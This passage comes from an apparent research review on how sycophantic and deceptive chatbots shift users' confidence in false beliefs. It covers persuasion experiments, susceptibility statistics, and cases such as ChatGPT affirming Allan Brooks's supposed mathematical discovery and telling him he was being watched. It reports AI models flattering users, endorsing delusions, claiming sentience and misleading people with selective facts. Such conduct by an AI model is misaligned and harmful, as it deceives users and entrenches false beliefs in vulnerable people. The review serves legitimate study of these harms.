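| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
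| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the models were not consistently more persuasive when they argued for the truth. GPT-4o moved people about as far towards a theory as away from it. But very large changes were more common in the direction of the truth. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

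GPT-5.2 is missing from the table because it mostly refused to argue for the theories. It usually argued against them instead, and confidence in the theories fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

Costello and colleagues didn't include a comparison group that had no conversation or talked about something else. They relied on earlier findings that unrelated chats barely change belief, which fits the 1.4-point fall in *Just the Facts*. Answering the same question twice can't explain the changes, because they went in opposite directions depending on the model's instructions.

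Telling the model to use only accurate claims cut the rise in confidence by about two thirds, partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. False claims cannot fully explain the rise that remained. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, confidence still rose by 10.7 points with the unrestricted model, 11.5 with standard GPT-4o and 5.1 with the version told to be accurate. A model can mislead people with true facts by leaving out their context, as the assistant did in the Great Wall example.

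Corrections could reverse these new beliefs. One participant who was 49% sure that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose to 99% after talking with GPT-4o, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the model's false claims. Across the first experiment, corrections lowered confidence by 19.2 points, leaving people less convinced than when they started. The corrections came immediately, so the experiments didn't test whether they would work after people had believed the theory for weeks.

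Even a one-sentence explanation can increase belief in a falsehood. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). After each rating, an AI system labelled the statement true or false, and people could revise their answer. Half the participants saw only the labels, and the other half also saw a reason written by GPT-3. About half the feedback was deceptive.

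Calling a false headline true raised belief in it by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive reason raised it by another 0.32, for a total of about a quarter of the scale. In one example, the system supported a false headline about an "Abort-a-Palooza" by mentioning a national bus tour. The analysis appears to compare deceptive feedback with honest feedback, so part of the 0.71 points would come from honest labels lowering belief.

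Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. They had screened the explanations for quality, so the results apply to well-chosen deceptions rather than to GPT-3's typical output.

The explanations did not depend on what participants believed. By chance, some people who already believed a false headline must have received a deceptive explanation that agreed with them, while others received one that contradicted them. The published results combine these groups. Separating them would give a direct estimate of how much a brief false affirmation adds to someone's confidence.

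### How persuading someone differs from affirming them

People who are already sure of a false claim have little room to become surer. Some evidence might be twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, that evidence would raise the confidence of a person who was 50% sure by 17 percentage points, but would raise the confidence of a person who was 80% sure by only 9. Equally strong evidence against the claim would lower the second person's confidence by 13 points.

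Affirmation can look weaker than persuasion even when its evidence is just as good. In the conspiracy experiments, arguments from GPT-4o without safeguards raised undecided people's confidence in a conspiracy theory from about 55% to 69%, a rise of 14 points that multiplied their odds by about 1.8. If those arguments multiplied the odds of a believer who began 81% sure by the same amount, that person's confidence would rise by only about 7 points, to 88%.

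The true figure could be lower because committed believers have probably heard many of the arguments before, or higher if they scrutinize supporting claims less carefully than undecided people do. Costello and colleagues left whether AI can entrench existing believers to future research.

Hackenburg and colleagues' results show a similar pattern for political opinions. The average effect was 9.4 points overall but 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the model's position, so everyone else must have moved less on average. If half the participants initially disagreed, the others moved only about 3.6 points. That group includes people with no strong view as well as people who already agreed, so arguing for what someone already thinks may have had an even smaller effect.

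Persuaders and affirming assistants also use personal information differently. A persuader uses a profile to find better arguments for a fixed position, while an affirming assistant, which has no fixed position, can use one to infer what the user wants to hear. In tests described earlier, memory profiles often made models more likely to agree with users who were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues fixed the model's position, so their 0.43-point estimate doesn't include this effect.

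No published experiment appears to have given an assistant a real user's stored profile and then measured the user's confidence in a false belief. *Just the Facts* measured confidence after a tailored reply, but the model argued against the belief and knew only what the participant had just written. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model real personal details but measured political agreement.

A suitable experiment would recruit people who hold a checkable false belief and already have a chat history. It would randomly assign them to talk with an ordinary assistant that has access to their profile, talk with the same assistant without the profile, or have no conversation. Researchers would not tell the assistant which side to take, so the results would include any effect of the profile on whether it agreed with the false belief.

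The average effect might be hard to detect. Invented profiles raised undue agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. If an affirming reply leaves a user 10 points more certain than a non-affirming one, 7 points more affirming replies would raise average certainty by only 0.7 points. Detecting that would take roughly 7,000 people per group if changes in certainty typically vary by 15 points. The effect could be larger with a model that depends more on the profile. A 45-point increase, which Jain and colleagues found for Gemini 2.5 Pro, would raise average certainty by 4.5 points under the same assumption.

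## Who is most susceptible?

A 4-point rise in average certainty could mean that nearly everyone becomes slightly surer, or that one person in ten becomes 40 points surer and the rest don't change. Researchers have suggested many traits that might make some people respond more strongly to affirmation, including ignorance of the subject and a tendency towards delusions. None has a well-established effect, and most experiments on affirmation were too small to detect one.

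### What a claim of susceptibility requires

Suppose that, after talking to an affirming assistant, novices are 75% sure that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and astronomers are 20% sure. Among similar people who had no chat, novices are 70% sure and astronomers are 10% sure. The novices believe the claim more strongly in both cases, but the astronomers in this example are more susceptible, because affirmation raised their confidence by 10 points and the novices' by only 5.

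A claim of susceptibility is therefore about a difference between two effects:

$$(A_1 - C_1) - (A_2 - C_2)$$

Here $A$ is a group's average certainty after affirmation, $C$ is its average certainty in the control condition, and the numbers identify the two groups. Statisticians call this difference an interaction and the trait that separates the groups a moderator.

### Why most samples are too small

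Comparing two effects takes far more people than measuring one. Suppose researchers divide $N$ people evenly between an affirming assistant and a control condition, and answers have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The standard error of the average effect, which measures its imprecision, is $2\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. If half the people are novices and half are experts, comparing the two groups requires estimating the effect separately in each. Each estimate is less precise because it uses half as many people, and subtracting one from the other combines their errors, so the standard error of the difference is twice as large, $4\sigma/\sqrt{N}$.

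To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$, it must be about 2.8 times the standard error. The number of people required is

$$N = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 4\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

The table assumes a standard deviation of 20 points.

| What the researchers want to detect | People needed |
|---|---|
| An average effect of 4 points | 800 |
| A 4-point difference in effect between two equal halves | 3,100 |
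| A 2-point difference in effect between two equal halves | 12,500 |
| A 2-point difference when one person in ten has the trait | 35,000 |

If confidence in a false belief rose by 5 points among novices and 3 among experts, the 2-point difference would be substantial, but detecting it would take 16 times as many people as detecting the average rise of 4 points.

The first experiment in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* divided 1,083 people among four groups. Under the same assumptions, comparing two of those groups would reliably show that the effect differs between, say, men and women only if the difference was at least about 10 points, more than twice the average effect on certainty. Adjusting for people's first ratings would help, but it would have to remove more than half of the spread to make even a 4-point difference detectable.

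### Attitudes to AI

Cheng and colleagues tested more traits than any other study covered here: age, gender, ethnicity, the Big Five personality dimensions, attitudes to AI and experience with it. Endorsement made people feel more in the right than disapproval did, and adjusting for all these traits barely changed the estimated difference. It went from 2.07 to 2.11 points for imagined conflicts and from 1.03 to 1.06 for real ones.

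The researchers also tested whether the size of the effect varied with each trait. After correction for multiple tests, it varied significantly only with attitude to AI, and only for imagined conflicts. The effect was 0.31 points larger for each additional point of positive attitude (corrected p = 0.002). The published standard errors suggest that attitudes typically varied by about 1.5 points from the average. If so, endorsement would have moved a fairly enthusiastic person by about 2.5 points and a fairly sceptical one by about 1.6.

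The result did not hold in the experiment on real conflicts (corrected p = 0.83). With 800 people, that experiment could reliably detect a difference between two equal halves of the sample only if the difference was at least about 0.65 points, over 60% of the average effect. Its other null results therefore don't rule out sizeable differences between people.

In the other experiment on imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues found that endorsement had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser more objective. The effect grew by 0.72 points for each unit of perceived objectivity.

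Both findings have a weakness, because people rated the adviser's objectivity and their own attitudes to AI after reading the reply. People have reason to call an adviser objective if they accepted its endorsement, or biased if they rejected its criticism. That alone would make endorsement seem to have a stronger effect on those who gave high ratings, even if everyone had been equally susceptible beforehand.

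Cheng and colleagues conclude that "almost anyone can be susceptible". Their results show that the effect isn't confined to an obvious group, such as people new to AI. But the average could rise by one point if half the participants moved by two points and the other half didn't move at all, perhaps because of a trait nobody measured.

### How often people use AI

Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who said they used AI at least weekly with those who used it less. The table shows how much, in standard deviations, a chat changed the gap between people with opposite initial inclinations. A negative number means the gap narrowed.

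| Participants | Default assistant | Affirming assistant | Effect of the extra affirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI at least weekly (1,029) | −0.26 | −0.03 | +0.23 |
| Use AI less often (481) | −0.10 | −0.03 | +0.06 |
| Use AI for personal advice (834) | −0.23 | −0.11 | +0.12 |
| Do not use it for personal advice (676) | −0.18 | +0.07 | +0.24 |

The default assistant drew frequent users further from their first inclination than it drew infrequent users (p = 0.02). Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that frequent users know assistants are sycophantic and correct for it. If infrequent users were more naive, the affirming assistant should have entrenched them more, but the two groups' results with that assistant were almost identical.

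Perhaps frequent users give an assistant's replies more weight, whether the replies support or challenge their beliefs. They rated the chats 0.43 SD more useful than infrequent users did, and the extra affirmation changed their decisions more. If so, they would benefit most from an assistant that mentions opposing facts, and would lose most of that benefit when it becomes more agreeable.

People who seek personal advice from AI responded *less* to the extra affirmation, which doesn't fit this explanation. With the affirming assistant, they differed significantly from people who don't seek such advice (p = 0.01). Among Bo and colleagues' 24 students, the affirming chatbot's disadvantage was larger for those who used AI less, which also contradicts the explanation.

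The sample size may explain some of this inconsistency. Even with 1,510 people making ten decisions each, the comparison between frequent and infrequent users could reliably detect only differences of about 0.20 SD or more, which is nearly as large as the average effect. The researchers measured decisions, so the results don't show who became more confident in a false belief.

### Little knowledge and low certainty

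Novices seem likely to be more susceptible because they have less knowledge to check an assistant's reply against. Bo and colleagues studied novices without comparing them to experts, so their study can't show whether knowledge protects people.

Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks offer an indirect test of whether people who know less are more susceptible, because people presumably have less idea what to do in a complex task than in a simple one. The affirming assistant changed the gap between opposing groups by −0.04 SD in complex tasks and +0.03 SD in simple ones, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.35). However, this test compares types of task rather than users with different levels of knowledge.

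There is a stronger case that people who start out unsure are susceptible. They have more room to gain confidence, and in the study by Jones and colleagues, very unsure students became far more confident, although the model was disagreeing with them.

Whether a larger shift in confidence means greater susceptibility depends on the scale used to measure it. A reply that multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor adds more percentage points for someone who is 50% sure than for someone who is 80% sure. The first person looks more susceptible in percentage points, although both gave the reply the same weight.

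Batista and Griffiths argue that affirmation does the most damage to people who are uncertain or exploring a misconception. If a user's beliefs already fit the evidence, affirmation only narrows their view. This conclusion comes from their mathematical model, which assumes that all users reason the same way and differ only in their prior beliefs.

### Need for closure, and age

Need for closure is a preference for a definite answer over continued uncertainty. Someone with a strong need for closure might accept an AI's "Yes, exactly" and stop looking, while someone more comfortable with doubt would ask another question. This prediction is theoretical, and Cheng and colleagues did not test it.

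How confident people are in a belief can be a misleading guide to how susceptible they are to affirmation, as the results for age show. In imagined conflicts, older participants rated themselves as less right, by 0.014 points per year of age, or about half a point over 40 years. But age did not significantly change how much endorsement raised that rating. In real conflicts, age made no significant difference to either. The participants were adults averaging 36 to 38 years old, so the results don't show whether teenagers are more susceptible.

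### Loneliness and attachment

Lonely people use some chatbots more, but it's less clear that affirmation affects them more. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites a study by Bethanie Maples and colleagues in which 90% of students using a companion chatbot were lonely, a much higher share than among comparable students. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week randomized trial by Fang and colleagues. The assigned conditions had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it.

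These findings are correlational, so loneliness may lead people to chatbots, heavy use may make people lonelier, or both. The findings also concern loneliness and dependence, not confidence in false beliefs.

Loneliness could make users more susceptible by making an assistant seem more like a person whose agreement counts. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) followed people for 21 days and found that those who were lonelier at the start did not see the chatbot as more human-like (correlation 0.03, p = 0.83). Judging by the reported figures, the group included only several dozen people, so the study could have missed a weak link. People with a stronger desire to connect with others did see the chatbot as more human-like.

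Attachment to a chatbot may not make its agreement more convincing. When Cheng and colleagues asked people to imagine conflicts, a friendly tone in the assistant's reply made no significant difference to their judgments. But participants saw only a single reply from an unfamiliar assistant, while attachment to a companion chatbot can develop over months.

### Proneness to delusion or mania

People prone to delusions, which are false beliefs held despite clear evidence against them, seem especially likely to be harmed by an assistant that agrees with everything. Psychiatrists have described patients who appear to have been harmed this way. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes one of them, a man with drug-induced mania whose delusions a chatbot confirmed. But the drugs alone could have caused his delusions.

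Most other work on the subject is theoretical. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on "AI psychosis", of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots with simulated users. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerabilities and pattern of use combine with sycophancy to produce delusions. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, suggest that dependence on a chatbot could similarly interact with a vulnerability to psychosis. Both are hypotheses, and neither paper estimates how much greater the risk is.

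Case reports can't establish who is most susceptible, because they leave out vulnerable people who used a chatbot without harm and don't show what would have happened without one. Conlon and Schwardmann put ChatGPT's weekly users at one billion by 2026. At a typical rate of about 25 first psychotic episodes per 100,000 people a year, about 250,000 of those users would have one each year even if chatbots had no effect. Many would probably discuss their delusions with a chatbot.

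Long conversations with a chatbot at night could also be a symptom of mania rather than its cause, because mania makes people talk more, sleep less and feel sure of themselves. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, which collects published cases and commentaries, lists people prone to psychosis and socially isolated patients as vulnerable. In one entry, exposure was "not systematically quantified", which makes it hard to tell how much the chatbot contributed.

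Ordinary experiments would probably miss even a large effect in such a rare group. Suppose affirmation raises certainty by 20 points in the 1% of people with some vulnerability and by 4 points in everyone else. With a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers would need about 5,000 people from the general population to detect the difference, and only 50 of them would have the vulnerability. If researchers recruited equal numbers of people with and without it, they would need only about 200. That experiment would raise an ethical problem, because it would affirm false beliefs in people at risk of delusions. Using harmless beliefs, such as wrong guesses in the number puzzle, might make it acceptable.

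### More affected or more exposed?

Two people can respond identically to affirmation and still end up with very different levels of confidence in a false belief. Suppose each affirming answer makes a user one point more confident in a theory. One user asks three neutral questions a week, and the assistant affirms the theory in one of its answers. Another asks 20 leading questions a week, and the assistant affirms it in 12. If the effects add up, the first user gains one point a week and the second gains 12. This difference comes entirely from exposure to affirmation, though an observer might mistake it for a difference in susceptibility.

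People's exposure to affirmation from AI depends on how they ask as well as how often. In the Meta team's tests, models gave more undue agreement to users who seemed closed to disagreement, so people who are sure of a false belief may be more exposed than people who are unsure. Noshin and colleagues found that some isolated users deliberately sought affirming replies.

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) analyzed users' own accounts of compulsive chatbot use. Loneliness came up in 23 accounts, mostly in connection with companion chatbots. The paper also describes an "epistemic rabbit hole", in which people compulsively ask open-ended questions and try to convince themselves they are being productive. These users could receive a lot of affirmation without feeling any attachment to the assistant.

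Young people are probably more exposed. Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly a third of US teenagers said they had serious conversations with AI instead of people, and nearly half of US adults under 30 had asked AI for relationship advice.

In most experiments, researchers deliberately remove differences in how people use AI. They decide which assistant people talk to and for how long, and Conlon and Schwardmann even supplied the opening message. This lets researchers measure the effect of a conversation, but not any harm that comes from heavier use or more leading questions.

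When Conlon and Schwardmann asked people which tasks they wanted AI help with, people more often chose complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less often chose moral ones. The default assistant narrowed the gap between opposing groups by 0.20 SD whether or not people had wanted its help. For these decisions, at least, people did not seek help where it was most likely to entrench their views.

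### Which candidates have the best evidence?

The table ranks traits by the strength of the evidence that they increase the confidence people gain from each affirming conversation, so a low-ranked trait may still have a large effect. Proneness to delusion could matter more than any other trait, but nobody has measured its effect against a comparison group. Age comes last because researchers tested it in adults and found no significant difference.

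| Trait | Kind of evidence | More affected per conversation? | More exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low initial certainty | Experimental for persuasion, theoretical for affirmation | Probably, when measured in points | Perhaps less |
| Trust in AI | Experimental, with mixed results | Possibly | Probably |
| Proneness to delusion or mania | Clinical | Plausible but untested | Probably during mania |
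| Little knowledge of the subject | Experimental, but without experts for comparison | Plausible but untested | Unknown |
| Loneliness and attachment | Correlational | Unknown | Yes |
| Need for closure | Theoretical | Unknown | Unknown |
| Age | Experimental, in adults only | No difference found | Younger people probably are |

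## What happens over long conversations and weeks of use?

The experiments on affirmation measured certainty within minutes of a short chat. People who became convinced of something false with an assistant's help usually describe weeks of daily use, which no experimenter has tried to reproduce. Evidence about longer use comes from individual cases, donated chat logs and one company's study of its own users' conversations. These sources show what assistants wrote, but they rarely show how certain users were of their beliefs, and they include no comparison group of people who didn't use an assistant.

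### Nineteen days with a mathematical discovery

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter from Cobourg, Ontario, came to believe he had invented a new kind of mathematics. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) tells the story from his chats with ChatGPT. On 6 May, after watching a video about pi with his son, Brooks asked ChatGPT about it and remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". By the time they had exchanged 36 messages, Brooks had suggested that numbers might change over time, and ChatGPT had told him that some of the most advanced thinkers were only beginning to whisper what he was saying.

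Brooks had doubts from the start. He asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT replied, "Not even remotely crazy". When he said he hadn't finished high school, it pointed out that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either. It then guided him through running code he didn't understand, and by 8 May it was telling him the theory was worth patenting. ChatGPT also told him his method could break modern encryption, and on 15 May he wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police to warn them. Two days later ChatGPT told him a security agency was probably watching him, and he began checking the street through his curtains.

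Brooks's questions suggest that his certainty went up and down, though nobody asked him to rate it. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues report that he had no psychiatric history and that ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times that the discovery was real. That is two or three times a day, and someone who was 99% sure would have had little reason to keep asking. He also took other people's doubts to ChatGPT. When his brother told him to snap out of it, ChatGPT argued that Brooks was not having delusions of grandeur.

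Outside evidence ended the episode. Brooks had written to dozens of researchers about a message from aliens that ChatGPT claimed to have decoded, and their silence bothered him. On 24 May he consulted Google's Gemini. When he had consulted it once before, it had replied that he would be an almost unprecedented genius if the theory worked. This time he presented the discovery as a hypothetical and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that the discovery was real at close to 0%. He then pasted each assistant's replies into the other for half an hour, until ChatGPT said the work was fake.

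Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later used the company's tools to analyze one of the conversations, which had more than 200 messages. According to Milton, ChatGPT agreed unwaveringly with Brooks in 86% of its messages and praised him as unique in 91%. OpenAI had withdrawn its overly flattering update to GPT-4o about a week before Brooks asked about pi, so that update can't explain what happened. Milton suggests that a new memory feature helped ChatGPT tailor its replies to him, but nobody has tested this. The length of the conversation may also have mattered. Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025) reports that Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude, said chatbots in long conversations can struggle to recognize that they have wandered into absurd territory.

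Brooks is suing OpenAI, which gives him a reason to emphasize ChatGPT's role, but the transcript shows who introduced each claim. Other cases lasted longer. Milton describes Joe Alary, who spent five months and more than $25,000 on an AI companion that he believed would lead to a unified theory of physics. He gave up when programmers he had hired found nothing usable in his files. Alary and Brooks both made claims that other people could check, but a belief that the assistant is secretly conscious is much harder to test.

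### What a count of cases can show

The Human Line Project is a support organization for people who say chatbots have harmed them psychologically. Étienne Brisson co-founded it after a relative came to believe he was in love with an AI. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* cites a count of almost 300 cases. Audience Intelligence, a website summarizing a BBC investigation, gives a later figure of 414.

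These counts show that such episodes happen repeatedly and that many follow a similar course, but not how common they are. Someone is counted only if they or a relative recognize the problem, hear about the group and get in touch, so the true number could be far higher. Publicity alone could explain the growth from 300 to 414. The counts also can't show that chatbots cause delusions, because a few hundred reports could easily come from the many users who would have had a first psychotic episode anyway.

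### What the chat logs contain

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analyzed 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The users came through journalists, a public call for volunteers, or the Human Line Project, where Brooks helped with recruitment, so the logs are not independent of the cases described above. Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. Two users account for 48% of the messages, but the rates below are averages across users, so those two don't dominate them.

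The researchers had a language model label every message, then compared a small sample of its labels with the majority view of three human raters.

| What the assistant did | Share of its messages | Labels that human raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed or encouraged the user | 65% | 15 of 18 |
| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Summarized what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
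| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |

The figure for grand significance is probably much too high. If human raters rejected about two thirds of all those labels, as they did in the sample, the true share would be nearer 12%. The figures for affirmation and for endorsing delusions are more reliable. Moore and colleagues also report an overall sycophancy rate, which they give as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures include summaries of what the user said, which don't necessarily affirm anything.

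An assistant that affirms users in 65% of its messages might do the same for people who never become delusional. The study has no logs from such people, so it can't show whether the users it studied received unusual amounts of affirmation. Moore cautiously told Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals.

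After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as it was after other messages at the same relative position. Conversations also tended to continue for longer after messages that attributed grand significance to the user. Such messages might keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed in a conversation may also prompt the assistant to send more of them.

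Where the model was known, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, which is old by late 2026. *DelusionEval* (2026) tests newer models by having them continue 677 conversation histories from 18 users who reported delusional spirals. It finds that current models still show behaviours typical of the spirals. The test is demanding because the histories may already contain an assistant's endorsements of the delusion.

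### Who influences whom?

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used nearly the same set of messages to study whether users and assistants influence each other. In their statistical model, every message that endorses a delusion makes later endorsements more likely, and its influence fades with each turn. For a user's message, the model can be written as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_{A}\,z_{A} + \beta_{U}\,z_{U}$$

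where $p$ is the probability that the message endorses a delusion and $\alpha$ sets the user's baseline. The terms $z_A$ and $z_U$ are the remaining influence of the assistant's and the user's own earlier endorsements, and the $\beta$ values give the strength of each. A matching equation describes the assistant's messages. The table converts the average influences into multiples of the odds.

| Influence of earlier endorsements | Average effect on the odds | Turns until half of a message's influence is gone |
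|---|---|---|
| Assistant on user | × 1.5 | 0.8 |
| User on their own later messages | × 1.5 | 2.4 |
| User on assistant | × 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Assistant on its own later messages | × 3.0 | 2.5 |

The assistant's influence on itself was the largest. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so, even when the user's latest message did not endorse one. This may help explain why Brooks got a different answer from a new conversation with Gemini, which contained no earlier endorsements.

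The assistant's influence on the user is the part that matters for users' confidence. When Mehta and colleagues removed this influence from their statistical model, it predicted the messages significantly worse, which they take as support for a feedback loop. An assistant's endorsements therefore help predict what users write next, even after accounting for users' own earlier messages. But a change of subject could produce the same pattern. If a conversation turns from recipes to the user's theory of consciousness, both sides will start endorsing the theory, and whoever does so first will seem to influence the other.

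Some of the apparent influence could also come from the labelling. The language model that labelled each message saw the three messages before it, so a delusional message from the assistant might have led it to label an ambiguous reply from the user as delusional too. The labels are also based only on what people wrote, so they may miss changes in confidence. A user who goes from 60% to 95% certain of a theory may endorse it in the same words throughout.

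### How common are conversations that distort beliefs?

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, language models read the conversations and the researchers saw only ratings and summaries. One model filtered out conversations with no apparent risk, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest for *reality distortion potential*, meaning their potential to give users false beliefs. A severe rating meant, for example, that Claude had confirmed a delusion or presented invented information as fact.

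About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In about one in 2,100 (0.048%), the user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, judging by what they wrote or said they had done. This second group can include conversations with only moderate potential, so it is not simply a subset of the first. Most users in the second group expressed continued belief rather than regret.

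Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by sycophantically validating what they already thought, and it rarely fabricated things outright. In most groups of similar conversations, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Users typically asked for confirmation, received it and built a larger claim on it, much as Brooks did.

These rates are per conversation, so the number of people affected depends on how severe cases are distributed among users. Suppose everyone has ten conversations a week. If severe cases were spread at random, about a third of users would have at least one in a year. If each affected user had 40 of them, only 1% of users would be affected. The researchers could not follow people from one conversation to the next, so they can't tell which scenario is closer to the truth.

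The ratings are also approximate. The main rating model was within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a conversation it rated "severe" could often be one that humans would rate "moderate". The filter missed roughly a tenth of the relevant conversations. Adopted false beliefs are probably undercounted, since people can become convinced without telling the assistant.

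Anthropic was studying its own product, and Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. But Anthropic also published an unflattering trend. Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. This measure includes reality distortion as well as handing moral judgments and personal decisions to the assistant.

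The rise coincided roughly with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual and also appeared within individual subjects such as relationships. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to any one cause. One possibility is that people may rate fewer ordinary conversations as models make fewer basic mistakes, which would make troubling ones a larger share of rated conversations. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, including those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Training a model on such ratings could make the problem worse.

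### Does added certainty last?

The short experiments on affirmation can't show whether a rise in certainty fades overnight or lasts until the next conversation, and a lasting rise matters much more. The trials mentioned earlier that lasted three or four weeks did not report on confidence in false beliefs.

The closest evidence comes from the persuasion studies described earlier, in which about 40% of the change in political opinion remained after a month and the fall in conspiracy beliefs lasted at least two months. Those studies tested attempts to change people's minds. Added certainty about a belief someone already held might last longer, because the person has their own reasons to return to the belief, or fade faster once the conversation stops supplying new arguments.

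Even partial persistence could matter to someone who uses an assistant often. Suppose each affirming chat adds $g$ points of certainty and a share $r$ of the accumulated rise survives until the next chat. The total rise then approaches

$$g + gr + gr^2 + \dots = \frac{g}{1-r}$$

If a chat adds 4 points of certainty, as in the gun-control experiment, and 40% of that gain remains after a month, someone who has one such chat a month would level off about 7 points above where they started. With one chat a week, the rise would be about 20 points. With one a day, the calculated rise would exceed 100 points, so the person would reach the top of the scale. Real gains would shrink as people heard the same arguments again and came closer to full certainty. Still, an effect that looks minor in a single session could be large for a daily user.

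Morrin and colleagues (2026) call for safety research to measure how people's certainty shifts after they use chatbots, how open they are to contrary evidence, and how they sleep afterward. They also want patients to be able to donate transcripts that researchers can link to the patients' health records, which would show whether unusual certainty came before or after heavy use.

### Does the assistant create, amplify or attract delusions?

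An assistant might create a false belief in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or strengthen one that was already forming. It might also attract people who are becoming ill and would have developed delusions anyway.

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) reports a case that is among the best evidence for the first possibility. A man in his twenties used ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and then for personal advice. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania and came to believe that he had found a way to predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs. He had never used drugs and had no personal or family history of mental illness. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

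Østergaard concludes that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The case is consistent with that, but the lack of an earlier manic episode doesn't rule out bipolar disorder, which often begins in early adulthood. Full recovery between episodes is also common. We can't tell whether ChatGPT caused the episode or supplied the subject of one that was already emerging, because we don't know what would have happened if he had written his thesis without it.

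Psychiatrists who have studied such cases tend to allow for more than one explanation. In *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, Joseph Pierre of the University of California, San Francisco, describes serious cases as rare and more likely in people with existing mental-health problems, though they can happen to others. Typically the person has been using a chatbot for hours, often instead of sleeping or eating. Loss of sleep can itself bring on mania, so a chatbot could contribute to an episode by keeping someone awake, regardless of what it wrote.

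According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, found that the cases he and his colleagues analyzed involved delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thinking typical of a chronic illness such as schizophrenia. This is some evidence against the idea that chatbots merely attract people who already have schizophrenia. But the cases may be unrepresentative, since people with severely disordered thinking are probably less likely to talk to a journalist.

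Delusions have long featured new technology, including radio and television, but a chatbot can reply to the user's theory. The neuropsychiatrist Tom Pollak told the Pulitzer Center that "for the first time the delusions are now happening with the machines". *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which a chatbot's agreeableness and a vulnerable user's biases reinforce each other, while the user grows more attached to the chatbot and more isolated from other people.

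In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), the philosopher Lucy Osler makes the related argument that people who routinely rely on an assistant to think, remember and tell their own story can come to hallucinate *with* it, rather than just receive the false statements it produces. Her argument draws on the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can extend beyond the brain to tools such as notebooks. While a notebook only stores a false belief, a chatbot can elaborate on it and also seem like another person who shares it, which makes the belief feel more real.

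On this view, the user and the assistant each supplied part of the delusion, so asking which of them produced it can be misleading. Brooks's transcript fits this description. He proposed that numbers change over time, and ChatGPT added the claims about broken encryption and surveillance. But Osler's argument is about how a shared delusion works, and we can't infer from it how often someone would have become deluded without the assistant.

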